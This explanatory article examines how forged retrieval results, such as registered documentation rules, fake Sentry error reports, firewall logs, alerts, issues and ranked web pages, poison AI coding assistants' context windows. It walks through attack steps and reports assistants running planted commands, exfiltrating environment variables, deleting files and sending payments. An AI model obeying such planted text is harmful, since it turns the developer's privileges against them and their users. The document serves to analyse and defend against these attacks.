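# Context window poisoning in AI coding assistants through forged retrieval results

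## What a coding assistant reads and what it can do

An AI coding assistant is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call other tools on a developer's behalf. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are among the best known. While it works, an assistant looks up material such as library documentation, web pages, bug reports and other people's code. This material normally goes into its context window, which is all the text the model receives to produce its next output.

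In context window poisoning, an attacker gets text into an assistant's context window through material it reads, in order to change what the assistant does. One way is to forge a retrieval result by writing text that passes for ordinary reference material, which a search or lookup returns to the assistant. Security researchers class this as a kind of indirect prompt injection, the general name for malicious instructions in content that a model reads during a task.

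The danger is fairly new because coding assistants could do much less until recently. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion to 2020–2022 and chat-based assistants to 2022–2024. Since then, assistants have also read files, run shell commands and browsed the web with little supervision. When an earlier assistant picked up a false statement about a library, it could only suggest code, and a person decided whether to use it. Today's assistants can act on the statement before anyone has looked at it.

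### One turn of the loop

In a harmless task, a developer has upgraded a charting library, and a script called report.py now stops with an import error because Python cannot find a function the script uses. The developer types "fix the import error in report.py".

What follows is a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes from inside OpenAI. The program around the model puts together a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. For the import error it might go like this:

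1. The model requests a run of report.py. The error message goes into the context window.
2. The model requests the contents of report.py, and those go in as well.
3. The model queries a documentation tool about the missing function. The tool returns a passage from the library's upgrade guide, according to which the function moved to another module in the new version.
4. The model requests an edit to the import line and a second run of the script. This time the script finishes.
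5. The model writes a short message: the function had moved, and the import now points to its new place.

Bolin calls all of this one turn. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* calls each round trip between model and tools a turn, so by that definition this would be five.

The new import line in step 4 comes from a passage that neither the developer nor the assistant's vendor wrote. This is fine, because the developer wants the documentation to change what the assistant does. A defence therefore has to let retrieved text influence the assistant in some ways, such as supplying a module name, but not in others, such as supplying a new task.

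The loop takes only 18 lines of code in the research prototype behind *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), and *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the same cycle in a company's in-house tool. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the program reassembles the entire context for every call, including old results that the task will never need again. The model therefore receives the passage from step 3 again at steps 4 and 5, and again with the developer's next request. The passage stays in the context until the conversation nears the window's limit and the program replaces the older part with a summary.

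### What fills the context window, and who writes it

The developer's request is one ingredient among several, and most of the others have different authors.

| Part of the context window | Who writes it | Can an outsider write it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions on behaviour and tool use) | The assistant's vendor, or a developer who replaces the default | No |
| Tool descriptions | The vendor for built-in tools, the server's operator for tools from outside | Only by running or taking over a server that the developer connects |
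| Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Anyone whose changes reach the repository | Sometimes, through an accepted contribution or a repository that the developer copies from elsewhere |
| Memory notes from earlier sessions | The model | Indirectly, if something the model read earlier shaped the notes |
| User request | The developer | No, apart from what the developer pastes in |
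| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, web page, issue or program output | Often |

Content in the last row is the easiest for an attacker to plant. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do, and even the weakest can post issues, pull requests and code comments and publish documentation or web pages. They assume that no attacker can change the system prompt or intercept the channel between user and assistant, but forging a result requires neither.

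Tool results are also the part of the window that tends to grow. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session about a login bug and gives the size of each part in tokens, the word fragments in which a model handles text. The developer's request takes up 45 tokens, the system prompt 4,200 and the project's instruction file 1,800. Before the assistant reports its fix, it reads four files (6,900 tokens), runs a code search (600) and runs the tests (1,200). These tool results total 8,700 tokens, about 190 times the length of the request. Anthropic chose the figures as representative values and did not measure them in real sessions, but they give a fair idea of how little of the window the developer typed. A long text does not necessarily have more influence than a short one.

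The developer also sees little of what the assistant reads. In the same session, the terminal shows only a one-line notice when the assistant reads a file, while the model receives the contents. A developer who watches the terminal throughout may never see the sentence that changed what the assistant did.

Bolin writes that each item in Codex's initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A tool result arrives as a separate type of item, with an identifier for the call that produced it. The identifier shows which lookup returned the text, but Bolin's example of such an item has no field for the text's author.

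### Retrieval and the Model Context Protocol

A coding assistant needs retrieval because its model's training data ends at some date. A charting library may have changed since then, and a company's private code was probably never in the data. A retrieval tool is any tool that fetches text for the assistant. It typically compares a query with a collection of documents and returns the few passages that fit best. It may look for shared words, or it may use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, to find text that is close in meaning but worded differently.

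For finding code inside a project, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists several methods in use: search commands that the model calls itself, indexes that the program builds in advance, embedding search, and a map of the repository in the initial prompt. For material outside the project, assistants have web search, page fetching, and any other sources the developer connects. In the import-error task, the documentation tool might return three passages out of thousands. The assistant sees only those three passages of the documentation, so an attacker has good reason to try to influence which ones are selected. A good match shows only that a passage resembles the query, not who wrote it or whether it is true.

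Many of the connected sources come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of the protocol's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in one 30-day period. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

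MCP distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the developer uses, here the coding assistant. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and a server might offer documentation, a database or an issue tracker. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host also gathers context from all its clients and enforces consent rules. A server can offer tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes these as "model-controlled", meaning that the model determines when to call them. In a session that a developer traced for *Claude Code Demystified*, the model's tool list included tools from Context7, a documentation server, and Linear, an issue tracker, and the model could call them in the same way as the built-in ones.

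The host controls how much of a server's answer the model then sees. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol leaves this open, and existing implementations put full tool outputs into the context window. The paper also studies a newer design in which the model writes a small program that calls the tools in an isolated environment, and only the program's final result enters the window. Less outside text reaches the model, but tool outputs and error messages now feed into running code. The paper identifies sixteen classes of attack that this design creates or makes worse.

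### The assistant's powers

To fix the import error, the assistant needs to read one file, consult one source, change one line and run one script, but it can usually do far more. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the assistant can run any command that the developer could, including build tools, package managers and git. It can also read and edit the project's files, and files elsewhere if the developer permits it. Web tools and package managers give it network access.

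A developer's machine often holds keys for the code host, the cloud provider and the package registry, in files or environment variables, and a command that runs under the developer's account can generally read them. Gumbley and Ryan, who write for the consultancy Thoughtworks, add that developers need unusually broad privileges to do their jobs. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, they worry that a compromised assistant could move from the developer's machine to production systems. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit what an assistant can do, but how much depends on the product and its settings.

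### Three conditions for an unwanted action

Now suppose that an attacker has published a page about the charting library. It answers the question about the missing function, and it also contains an instruction that has nothing to do with imports. Three things have to happen in a row before the instruction does any harm on the developer's machine. The lookup has to return the forged text and so put it in the context window. The model has to follow the instruction, which in practice means requesting a tool call that serves it. And the program has to execute that call, with no approval prompt, sandbox or missing permission in the way. As a formula:

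**P(action) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved) × P(executed, given followed)**

P is the probability in a single task. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, because each event on this route can occur only if the previous one did. It does not assume that the three events are independent.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that the lookup returns the forged text in 30% of tasks, that the model follows it in 10% of those cases, and that the program executes the resulting request half the time. Then P(action) = 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015. Out of 10,000 such tasks, 3,000 bring the forged text into the window, the model follows it in 300, and 150 end in the unwanted action. Lowering any one factor lowers the product:

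| Change (all numbers invented) | Retrieved | Followed | Executed | Actions in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 150 |
| Better selection of sources | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 75 |
| A more resistant model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Tighter limits on actions | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 15 |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the size of each improvement is invented, like the other figures. Halving any factor halves the product, so a defence should be judged by how far it can reduce its factor and how much it interferes with ordinary work. Reducing any one factor to zero would make the product zero. Otherwise, combining the defences multiplies their effects. All three improvements together would give 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00015, or 1.5 actions per 10,000 tasks.

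That last figure is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that each improvement leaves the other two factors unchanged. An attacker who has to write more carefully to get past better source selection may produce text that the model is also more likely to follow. The opposite could also happen, if wording that suits a search engine is unusual enough that the model is less likely to follow it.

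A test that puts the forged text straight into the context window sets the formula's first factor to 1. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant follows the instructions in that text, therefore measures at most the other two factors and overstates the risk per task where forged results are rare.

A small probability per task can add up over many tasks. At the invented rate of 1.5%, if tasks were independent and equally exposed, the chance of at least one unwanted action in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Halving the rate would only lower that to about 53%. Most real tasks never touch the poisoned topic, so the true figure for one developer should be much lower, but an attacker who poisons the documentation of a popular library can reach many developers.

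## How a forged search result differs from a malicious user prompt

Both attacks put an attacker's words into the context window. In user-prompt injection, also called direct prompt injection, the malicious instructions come through the user's own input, while in indirect prompt injection they come in other content the model reads, such as a forged search result.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave indirect prompt injection its name. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying for instance to get round content restrictions or extract the hidden system prompt. The paper considers an attacker who is someone else. This attacker can place instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and so reach other people's sessions without having any access to them.

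The researchers tested this on mock applications built on GPT-4, and on Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. The instructions steered the model in the mock applications and in Bing Chat, where they were hidden in the comments of a web page open beside the chat. With Copilot, an instruction in a code comment could change the suggestions, but its effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs. The demonstrations used 2023 systems and reported no success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it works today.

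### The two attacks compared

| | User-prompt injection | Forged retrieval result |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The person using the assistant | An outsider who takes no part in the session |
| Whom it harms | Usually the vendor, or the company that runs the application | The developer who asked for help, and people who rely on that developer's code |
| Authority of the channel | The user's own: the assistant should normally act on what arrives there | None: the assistant should treat what arrives there as information |
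| Does the user see the text? | Yes | Rarely |
| When a defence can inspect it | When the user submits the message | At the source, or in the middle of a task after each lookup |
| How many victims one text reaches | Usually one session | Everyone whose lookup returns it |
| How long it stays in place | Until the conversation ends or drops it | At the source, until somebody removes it |

User-prompt injection has little point on a developer's own machine, because the developer can already run any command that the assistant can. It becomes serious when a company lets strangers write to an assistant that uses the company's credentials, such as a bot that answers every new issue in a public repository.

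OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer (the customer who builds an application on the model), user and guideline. Tool messages and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages rank below all of these, at a level called "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in such content unless an instruction with authority delegates authority to that content.

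A malicious user therefore has some real authority, and the model has to judge whether a request exceeds it. A forged result has no authority, so it should be easier to handle, provided the model applies the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

People also have less chance to notice a forged result. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a person viewing a page could still affect Bing Chat. With a coding assistant, the text doesn't need to be hidden, since the terminal may show only that a lookup took place.

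Automatic checks can also miss a forged search result. At the time of the 2023 tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known type of jailbreak prompt, but similar prompts worked when they came in through a web page. A vendor can close that gap by running the same filter on tool results. Filtering would still be harder there, because every lookup would need checking and technical documentation is full of legitimate instructions to install, run or delete things. The operator of a documentation service can also inspect the text before any assistant requests it.

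As for reach, Greshake and colleagues thought that such attacks could affect millions of innocent users, though this was a projection.

The effect can also outlast the lookup. In most of the researchers' demonstrations, the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session. In a mock application with long-term memory, the model saved part of the injected text in its notes, where removing a forged page from the web would not have deleted it. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the instructions took effect again.

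### Why refusing harmful requests does little

Vendors train models to refuse harmful requests, which is an obvious defence against a malicious user. When a search result is forged, however, the request comes from a developer who wants something innocent, such as a repaired import, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Refusing the task because the result contains a planted instruction would also let the attacker stop the developer's work. The model should ignore the instruction and continue with the repair.

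OpenAI puts harmful instructions from users in one category of risk and malicious instructions hidden in a website in another, misaligned goals, which also includes misunderstandings of the task. For misaligned goals, it recommends following the order of authority, considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking when this is unclear.

The planted step may look harmless too. Suppose it has the assistant read a file of environment settings. Developers routinely ask for this, and the tool call is the same whether the instruction came from the developer or from a page about charts. A check that looks only at the call can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in where the instruction came from and whether the task needs it. An attacker can also divide a theft into ordinary steps, such as reading a file and later posting an issue that contains some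 of its text.

Some figures suggest that models resist more when the harm is obvious. Vaughan (2026), in *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, describes a benchmark that tests whether models prioritise instructions with more authority. Models resisted blatantly destructive actions, such as closing tickets in bulk or making unauthorised purchases, in 88–97% of cases. In two groups of subtler tests, one of them based on false content, they behaved correctly only half the time. Resistance was also weak against attempts to inject shell commands through tool outputs, the case that matters most for a coding assistant. Vaughan is a blogger describing the benchmark second-hand, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

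### Cases that fit neither description neatly

Direct and indirect injection are defined by how the text reaches the model. Greshake and colleagues also distinguished them by who is involved. In direct injection the user is malicious, while in indirect injection the user is innocent and a stranger is malicious. The two distinctions usually agree, but in several common situations they don't.

Suppose the developer finds a page about the import error, pastes it all into the chat unread, and adds "does this help?". Greshake and colleagues call this a user-driven injection. The text arrives in the user's message, as in user-prompt injection, but an attacker wrote it and the developer is the victim, as with a forged result. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text in a user's message has no authority, but unquoted plain text counts as an instruction from the user. The pasted page's authority therefore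 depends on whether the developer marked it as a quotation, which people in a hurry often fail to do. A defence that labels only tool results will miss the pasted page.

The assistant's decision is harder if the developer types "follow the setup guide". This delegates authority to whoever wrote the guide, so the assistant would be wrong to ignore its instructions. OpenAI excludes instructions that conflict with the implied intent of a higher-authority instruction, so a step that uploads the developer's keys should fall outside the delegation. But a step that installs the attacker's package falls within it, because setup guides normally include such steps. The assistant therefore still has to check whether the guide comes from the people the developer had in mind and whether the package is safe.

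Coding assistants load project instruction files automatically, and the files exist to instruct them. Maloyan and Namiot classify malicious ones as indirect injection. That makes sense if an outsider wrote the file, but these files normally hold the developer's own standing instructions, so an assistant can't treat them only as information.

In one product, such files could take priority over the developer's instructions. GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a June 2026 entry for Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors. Versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded prompt templates from the project the developer had opened. These templates could override or extend the assistant's system prompts, which outsiders normally can't change.

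A malicious tool description reaches the model before any result arrives, so a filter on search results would act too late to stop it. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, the host gives the model these descriptions so that it can choose between tools. The text therefore comes from outside, as in indirect injection, but nobody has retrieved anything. Maloyan and Namiot put it in a separate class of protocol-level attacks. The first factor in the formula for P(action) is close to 1 whenever the host loads the description.

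### Poisoning without an instruction

The last hard case is a passage that contains no instructions. For example, a forged upgrade guide might state only that the missing charting function has moved to another package, which belongs to the attacker. The assistant then changes the import to that package. This is context window poisoning, but it isn't prompt injection in the strict sense. A rule that tool results have no authority to give instructions doesn't prevent it, because the assistant is treating the guide as evidence, and a tool result may be the best available evidence about where a function is.

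*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), short for cross-origin context poisoning, describes an attack that doesn't even need a false statement. The attacker, a contributor to shared code, renames variables or functions without changing how the code works. When a colleague later asks for new code, the assistant automatically includes the altered code in the context, and the new names lead the model to write faulty or insecure code. The paper distinguishes this from prompt injection because it involves no malicious instruction. Maloyan and Namiot nevertheless classify it as a "semantic" prompt injection attack.

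In a demonstration, GitHub Copilot completed a search feature safely until one variable was renamed. It then put the search text into a database query without sanitizing it, which would let a visitor to the site tamper with the query. Štorek and colleagues reported this to GitHub and believe the specific attack no longer works.

They also automated the search for harmful renamings. Their program tries changes one at a time and, where the log-probabilities of the output tokens are available, records their average as a measure of the model's confidence. It then combines changes, starting with those that lowered confidence most, until the output fails or the query budget runs out. This works because two changes that each lower confidence tend to lower it further when combined.

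Across eight models, the attack turned correct programs into faulty ones in 83.67% of cases on average. On a separate security benchmark, the attack counted as successful if the code passed every functional test but failed at least one security test, and the average success rate was 52.26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had rates of 92% and 98% on the two sets of bug tests and 40% on the security tests.

The 52% rate measures how easily an extensive search could find a weak spot in these models, and I would not read it as the chance of a successful attack on a team. The search ran separately for each programming task, and the attack counted as a success if any variant worked. The search took an average of 20 to 501 queries to cause a bug and roughly 2,900 to 5,900 to cause a security flaw. A real attacker would have to guess what a colleague would ask for and reproduce the context in advance. Štorek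 and colleagues assume an attacker with commit rights who can copy the victim's setup, and they do not claim that a renaming found in one context will always work in another. The models are also old by now. But the test prompts contained only three solved problems chosen at random, and the researchers expect the larger and more relevant context in real assistants to make the attack stronger.

An origin label would not prevent the harm, because it would correctly attribute the renamed code to a colleague, but it could help people trace the cause afterwards. All seven assistants surveyed in the same paper gathered context automatically, and none let developers view, limit or log it.

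### Prompt injection or a supply-chain flaw?

People also disagree about how to classify a flaw in Context7, a documentation server, even though this case does contain instructions. Context7 sent AI assistants instructions that library owners had attached to their documentation, and an attacker could register as an owner. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls this a prompt injection vulnerability that takes effect when an assistant makes a routine documentation request. Others call it a supply-chain flaw, meaning a weakness in the outside components and services a developer relies on.

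VulnCheck, the company that assigned the flaw's identifier, published an advisory titled *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*. It classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, the entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses for improper neutralisation of input used for prompting a language model. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives.

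MITRE's category is an awkward fit for forged search results. Context7 supplies text, but the coding assistant builds the prompt. Both worked examples in the catalogue concern what a user types. In one, a chatbot compares two catalogue numbers, and an attacker types an extra instruction after a number. The fix is to accept only well-formed numbers, but documentation has no such format to enforce. MITRE notes that another category may suit cases where prompts come from third-party sources that should not have been trusted, such as indirect prompt injection.

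Classification also varies in practice. Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers insert text from link metadata into the prompt of OpenClaw, an AI agent. This is close to the wording of CWE-1427, but the entry lists the flaw under CWE-94, the number for code injection.

Dumbris (2026), in *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers*, classifies the Context7 case as a supply-chain attack rather than prompt injection. He argues that traditional prompt injection needs malicious text in a user-facing input, whereas here the attacker never touched the victim's prompt. The text sat on Context7's own platform and arrived through a server that developers had chosen to trust. He concludes that the defence belongs in a gateway between servers and assistants, and he promotes one such gateway, MCPProxy.

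His definition covers only direct prompt injection, and this case clearly fits the 2023 definition of indirect injection. His point about trust is still a good one, because the operator served the text and could have screened it. But the gateway neutralises passages that look like instructions, which is a defence against prompt injection. It also pins each server to a fixed version of its code, which would not have stopped this attack because the malicious instructions were data that an unmodified server delivered.

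Shen and colleagues group threats by the kind of remedy they need, which is a more useful test. They find "Prompt Injection" too coarse a category for this purpose. For malicious instructions in retrieved content, they recommend that the host, in this case the coding assistant, isolate that content. For identity and supply-chain problems, they recommend measures such as digital signatures and mutual authentication. The Context7 text came from the genuine server, so a signature from that server would have been valid. By this test, the case belongs mainly with prompt injection, even though the text came through a supplier.

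Both the supplier of the search result and the maker of the assistant have something to fix. Context7's operator, Upstash, added sanitisation within five days of learning about the flaw, according to Dumbris, and this protected Context7's users whichever assistant they had. The fix didn't cover other servers that pass on text from strangers. Only the makers of assistants can limit what their assistants do in response to results from any server. The official record lists only Context7 as affected, not any of the assistants, although VulnCheck's severity score of 6.4 out of 10 is based entirely on harm to systems other than Context7.

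## How forged text gets into the results

P(retrieved), the first factor in the formula, is itself a product of two probabilities. The assistant has to look something up on the attacker's subject, and the lookup has to return the attacker's text:

**P(retrieved) = P(lookup on the subject) × P(forged text returned, given such a lookup)**

In an invented example, 2% of a team's tasks involve a lookup about the charting library, and half of those lookups return the forged page. P(retrieved) is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 100 tasks in 10,000. An attacker can raise this figure by choosing a subject that developers look up often, or a source where little other text competes with the forged page. These two aims can conflict, because popular subjects tend to have plenty of genuine material.

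### Documentation servers with open registration

Context7, the server from the last section, gives assistants current documentation for software libraries. It had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7 and write "Custom Rules" for it, free text meant to help assistants interpret the documentation. A harmless rule for a charting library might be to use the new import path in version 3. Context7 sent the rules unedited to every assistant that looked up the library.

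Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could use this feature to send instructions of any kind, and they named the flaw ContextCrush. The attacker would register a library, put the instructions in its rules, and wait for a developer's assistant to ask about it. In their demonstration, the assistant searched for files of environment settings and sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled. It then deleted local files, because the rules presented this as a cleanup task.

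Once an assistant asked about the poisoned library, the second probability was close to 1, because the rules came with the documentation and didn't have to outrank other passages. The attacker's difficulty was getting anyone to ask about the library. A newly registered library has no users, and a developer with a question about a well-known library wants that library's entry.

An attacker could partly get round this by making an entry look like the right one. Noma's researchers pointed out that people can manipulate GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores, all of which help a library appear credible. They showed what happens after a query reaches a poisoned entry, but not how many ordinary queries an attacker could have drawn to it.

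Noma told Upstash, Context7's operator, about the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and deployed its fix on 23 February. The public disclosure followed on 5 March. At that point there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

NVD published its entry, CVE-2026-75130, on 18 August, almost six months after the fix. The entry contains no assessment by NVD itself. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck scored it 6.4, which is medium on a scale where critical starts at 9.0. VulnCheck credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma with the discovery.

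The components of the score help explain the difference. VulnCheck rated the attack as simple and possible over the network. It requires an ordinary account and nothing unusual from the victim. But the scoring system gives less weight to harm on other machines, the only kind counted here, than to damage to the flawed product itself. Neither the "critical" label nor the 6.4 score includes an estimate of how many lookups would have returned the attacker's text.

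### Error reports that anyone can send

Registering a library at least requires an account, but some services that assistants consult have to accept text from anyone to function.

One of them is Sentry, which collects error reports from running software so that developers can find out what went wrong on their users' machines. When a page on a company's website crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report. The code includes a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that directs the report to the right project.

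The visitor's browser needs the key, so any visitor can read it in the page's source. This is deliberate, and Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the key as safe to publish because it only lets people submit events, not access stored data. Sentry acknowledges that anyone can use the key to send events with any content, but says such abuse is rare. A customer can block particular addresses or replace the key, though visitors can also read the new key if it is in a public web page.

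This design was reasonable when people were the main readers of error reports. A false report might waste an engineer's time. But if a coding assistant reads the report and can also run commands, a stranger can send text to a program that has the developer's privileges.

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack that uses this route and called it "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps:

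1. The attacker finds the key in a website's source.
2. The attacker uses it to send Sentry a false error report.
3. A developer asks a coding assistant to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The assistant queries Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false report among the results.
5. The assistant runs the command in the report, with the developer's privileges.

The forgery depends on formatting. Sentry's server returns reports to the assistant as text with headings and sections. The attacker writes part of the report in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and code, so that the forged headings look like the server's own. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a false "Resolution" section that resembles Sentry's advice on fixing errors. When a developer asks the assistant for a fix, this section appears to provide one.

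The second probability is also high here. An assistant that fetches all unresolved issues will fetch the forged one, unless the project has so many that the server returns only some. The first probability depends on whether the team has connected an assistant to Sentry and uses it for debugging, which an attacker who reads the key on a website can't know.

### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet reports a success rate of 85% in its tests, more than 100 assistants that acted on forged errors, and 2,388 exposed organisations. These figures measure different things. They call for some caution because they are Tenet's own counts and the company sells a remedy for the problem.

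The 2,388 organisations had valid keys that an outsider could use to inject events. Sentry intends these keys to be public, so this is roughly the number of organisations that Tenet found using Sentry on their websites. Many of them may have no coding assistant connected to Sentry, so the figure is a poor guide to how many assistants would read a forged report.

The 85% figure comes from tests of popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It describes what happened once an assistant had a forged report to read, so it relates to the second and third factors of the main formula. Multiplying it by 2,388 would not give a valid estimate of how many organisations an attacker could compromise.

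Sources describe the third figure differently. Tenet says more than 100 agents acted "in controlled testing", with confirmed executions at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Muncaster reports over 100 real-world targets. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test package. These descriptions are not equivalent, because one organisation can have many assistants.

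Assuming that 100 organisations ran the test package and that Tenet sent a forged report to all 2,388, about 4% of them ran it (100 ÷ 2,388). An 85% success rate in tests could therefore coexist with a much lower rate across all the places an attacker might try. Even 4% would be serious, because sending another report costs almost nothing.

### Sentry's reply

On 3 June 2026, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Forkast, a news site, attributes this account to Tenet, so the phrase comes from the company that criticised Sentry. Sentry did add a filter that blocked the specific string Tenet had used in its tests. Such a filter can stop exact copies of a known attack, but it won't stop an attacker who writes a new report.

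According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, Sentry recommends middleware (software between the service and the assistant) as the only defence. This too is a second-hand report.

Sentry's position has merit because forged error reports are hard to tell from genuine ones. The service has to accept reports from browsers on strangers' machines, and an attacker could also get any secret that the website gave those browsers, so a signature made with that secret would prove very little. Checking the contents doesn't reliably identify forgeries either, because genuine reports can contain almost any text, including whatever a visitor typed into a form.

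The argument applies less well to the formatting. Even if Sentry can't tell who wrote a message, its MCP server can distinguish the text of a submitted event from the text the server adds, so it could keep a sender's headings from looking like its own. A model might still follow a false report, but the headings would no longer help disguise it.

### A forged report at a real company

Nutrient's *Emerging threats* describes such a report. On 3 June 2026, alerts with an unfamiliar title appeared in the software company's error-monitoring channel. According to the alert text, which looked like a page from an operations manual, no code change was needed. The text also gave a command for a diagnostic tool and included the output of an earlier run, supposedly three days old and due for renewal.

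An engineer working with a coding assistant in his terminal asked it to look into an alert. The assistant refused to run the command and warned him that the package's name was a suspicious imitation of a genuine one. The engineer also noticed that the error was 16 hours old and that a web search for the package found nothing, which was odd for a real production problem.

Nutrient's security team then examined the package without running it. Its program would have printed a reassuring diagnosis while sending the machine's environment variables, information about the project, and a list of credential files to an outside server. It would not have sent the contents of those files, but environment variables often include passwords and keys.

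The report seems to have been written for a machine reader. Sentry events can carry tags, short labels that developers use to sort errors. The tags in this report resembled permission settings. One named a command that the reader was allowed to run, and another indicated that there was no need to search the code. The package also checked whether it was running under one of several coding assistants. Sentry's intake rejected more injected text in another field, but that text still accompanied the event.

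It isn't clear who sent the report. It may have been part of Tenet's own research, since it arrived on the day Tenet contacted Sentry and closely resembles Tenet's published test, which also used a false "Resolution" section and a supposed diagnostic package. The package's traffic carried a header that named Tenet and described the traffic as a security scan for responsible disclosure, but Nutrient regards the header as a disguise.

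If a criminal sent the report, somebody was using the technique before Tenet published it. If Tenet sent it, the refusal is one of the failures to be expected with an 85% success rate. In either case, the forged text reached a real company's monitoring system and then an assistant, and the attack failed only when the assistant refused. The engineer was already suspicious when he asked, so the refusal is weak evidence of what an assistant would do if simply told to fix all open errors.

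### Logs, alerts and issues

Like Sentry, a company's other internal tools may be trustworthy but still contain untrustworthy text from outsiders. Nutrient lists support tickets, build output, chat messages and code-host comments among the places where such text turns up.

In August 2026, Tenet extended its attack to other services under the name "ghostjacking". Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes three versions, each of which gets forged text into the results in a different way.

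Many companies use Cloudflare's firewall to filter traffic to their websites. An attacker can send a request that the firewall will block, and the firewall will record it word for word in its log. When an analyst later asks an assistant to review blocked requests, the assistant reads the injected text from the log.

Datadog, a monitoring service, has a key for use in websites, much like Sentry's. Tenet found more than 2,700 publicly accessible Datadog keys and showed that an attacker could use one to plant a false urgent alert. If an engineer then asks an assistant to check for errors, the alert may enter the assistant's context window.

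The third version goes through Seer, Sentry's own AI system. Seer reads the forged report and repeats the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which a coding assistant then reads. Anyone tracing the assistant's information will find Sentry's analysis first, and has to go back another step to find the forged report. A defence that records only the immediate source would miss the forged report.

Tenet reports that the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in Cloudflare's recommended set-up. Its claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable is harder to accept, because it appears to rest on how many of these companies use the products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog). A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if an assistant reads its logs and has enough access to do damage.

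Issue trackers provide a more direct route. Anyone can usually open an issue on a public project, and a developer may then tell an assistant to fix it by number. The assistant fetches only that issue, so the forged text doesn't compete with other results. If a company's assistant reads every new issue automatically, both probabilities are close to 1, and the attacker only has to post an issue. In July 2026, the same problem appeared in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's widely used commercial service for hosting code and tracking work.

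### Web search

A forged web page has to compete in search results with every other page on its subject. Attackers can improve its chances as advertisers do, by writing it to suit the search engine's ranking. Error messages are good subjects because the software produces the same words on every machine, so an attacker can predict much of the query, and because an unusual message may have few genuine pages about it.

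Zscaler, a cybersecurity company, has found campaigns of this kind. The attackers got their pages to rank highly for errors that developers search for, and filled the pages with text meant to make an AI agent send a payment. Zscaler tested 26 models, and 4 made the payment.
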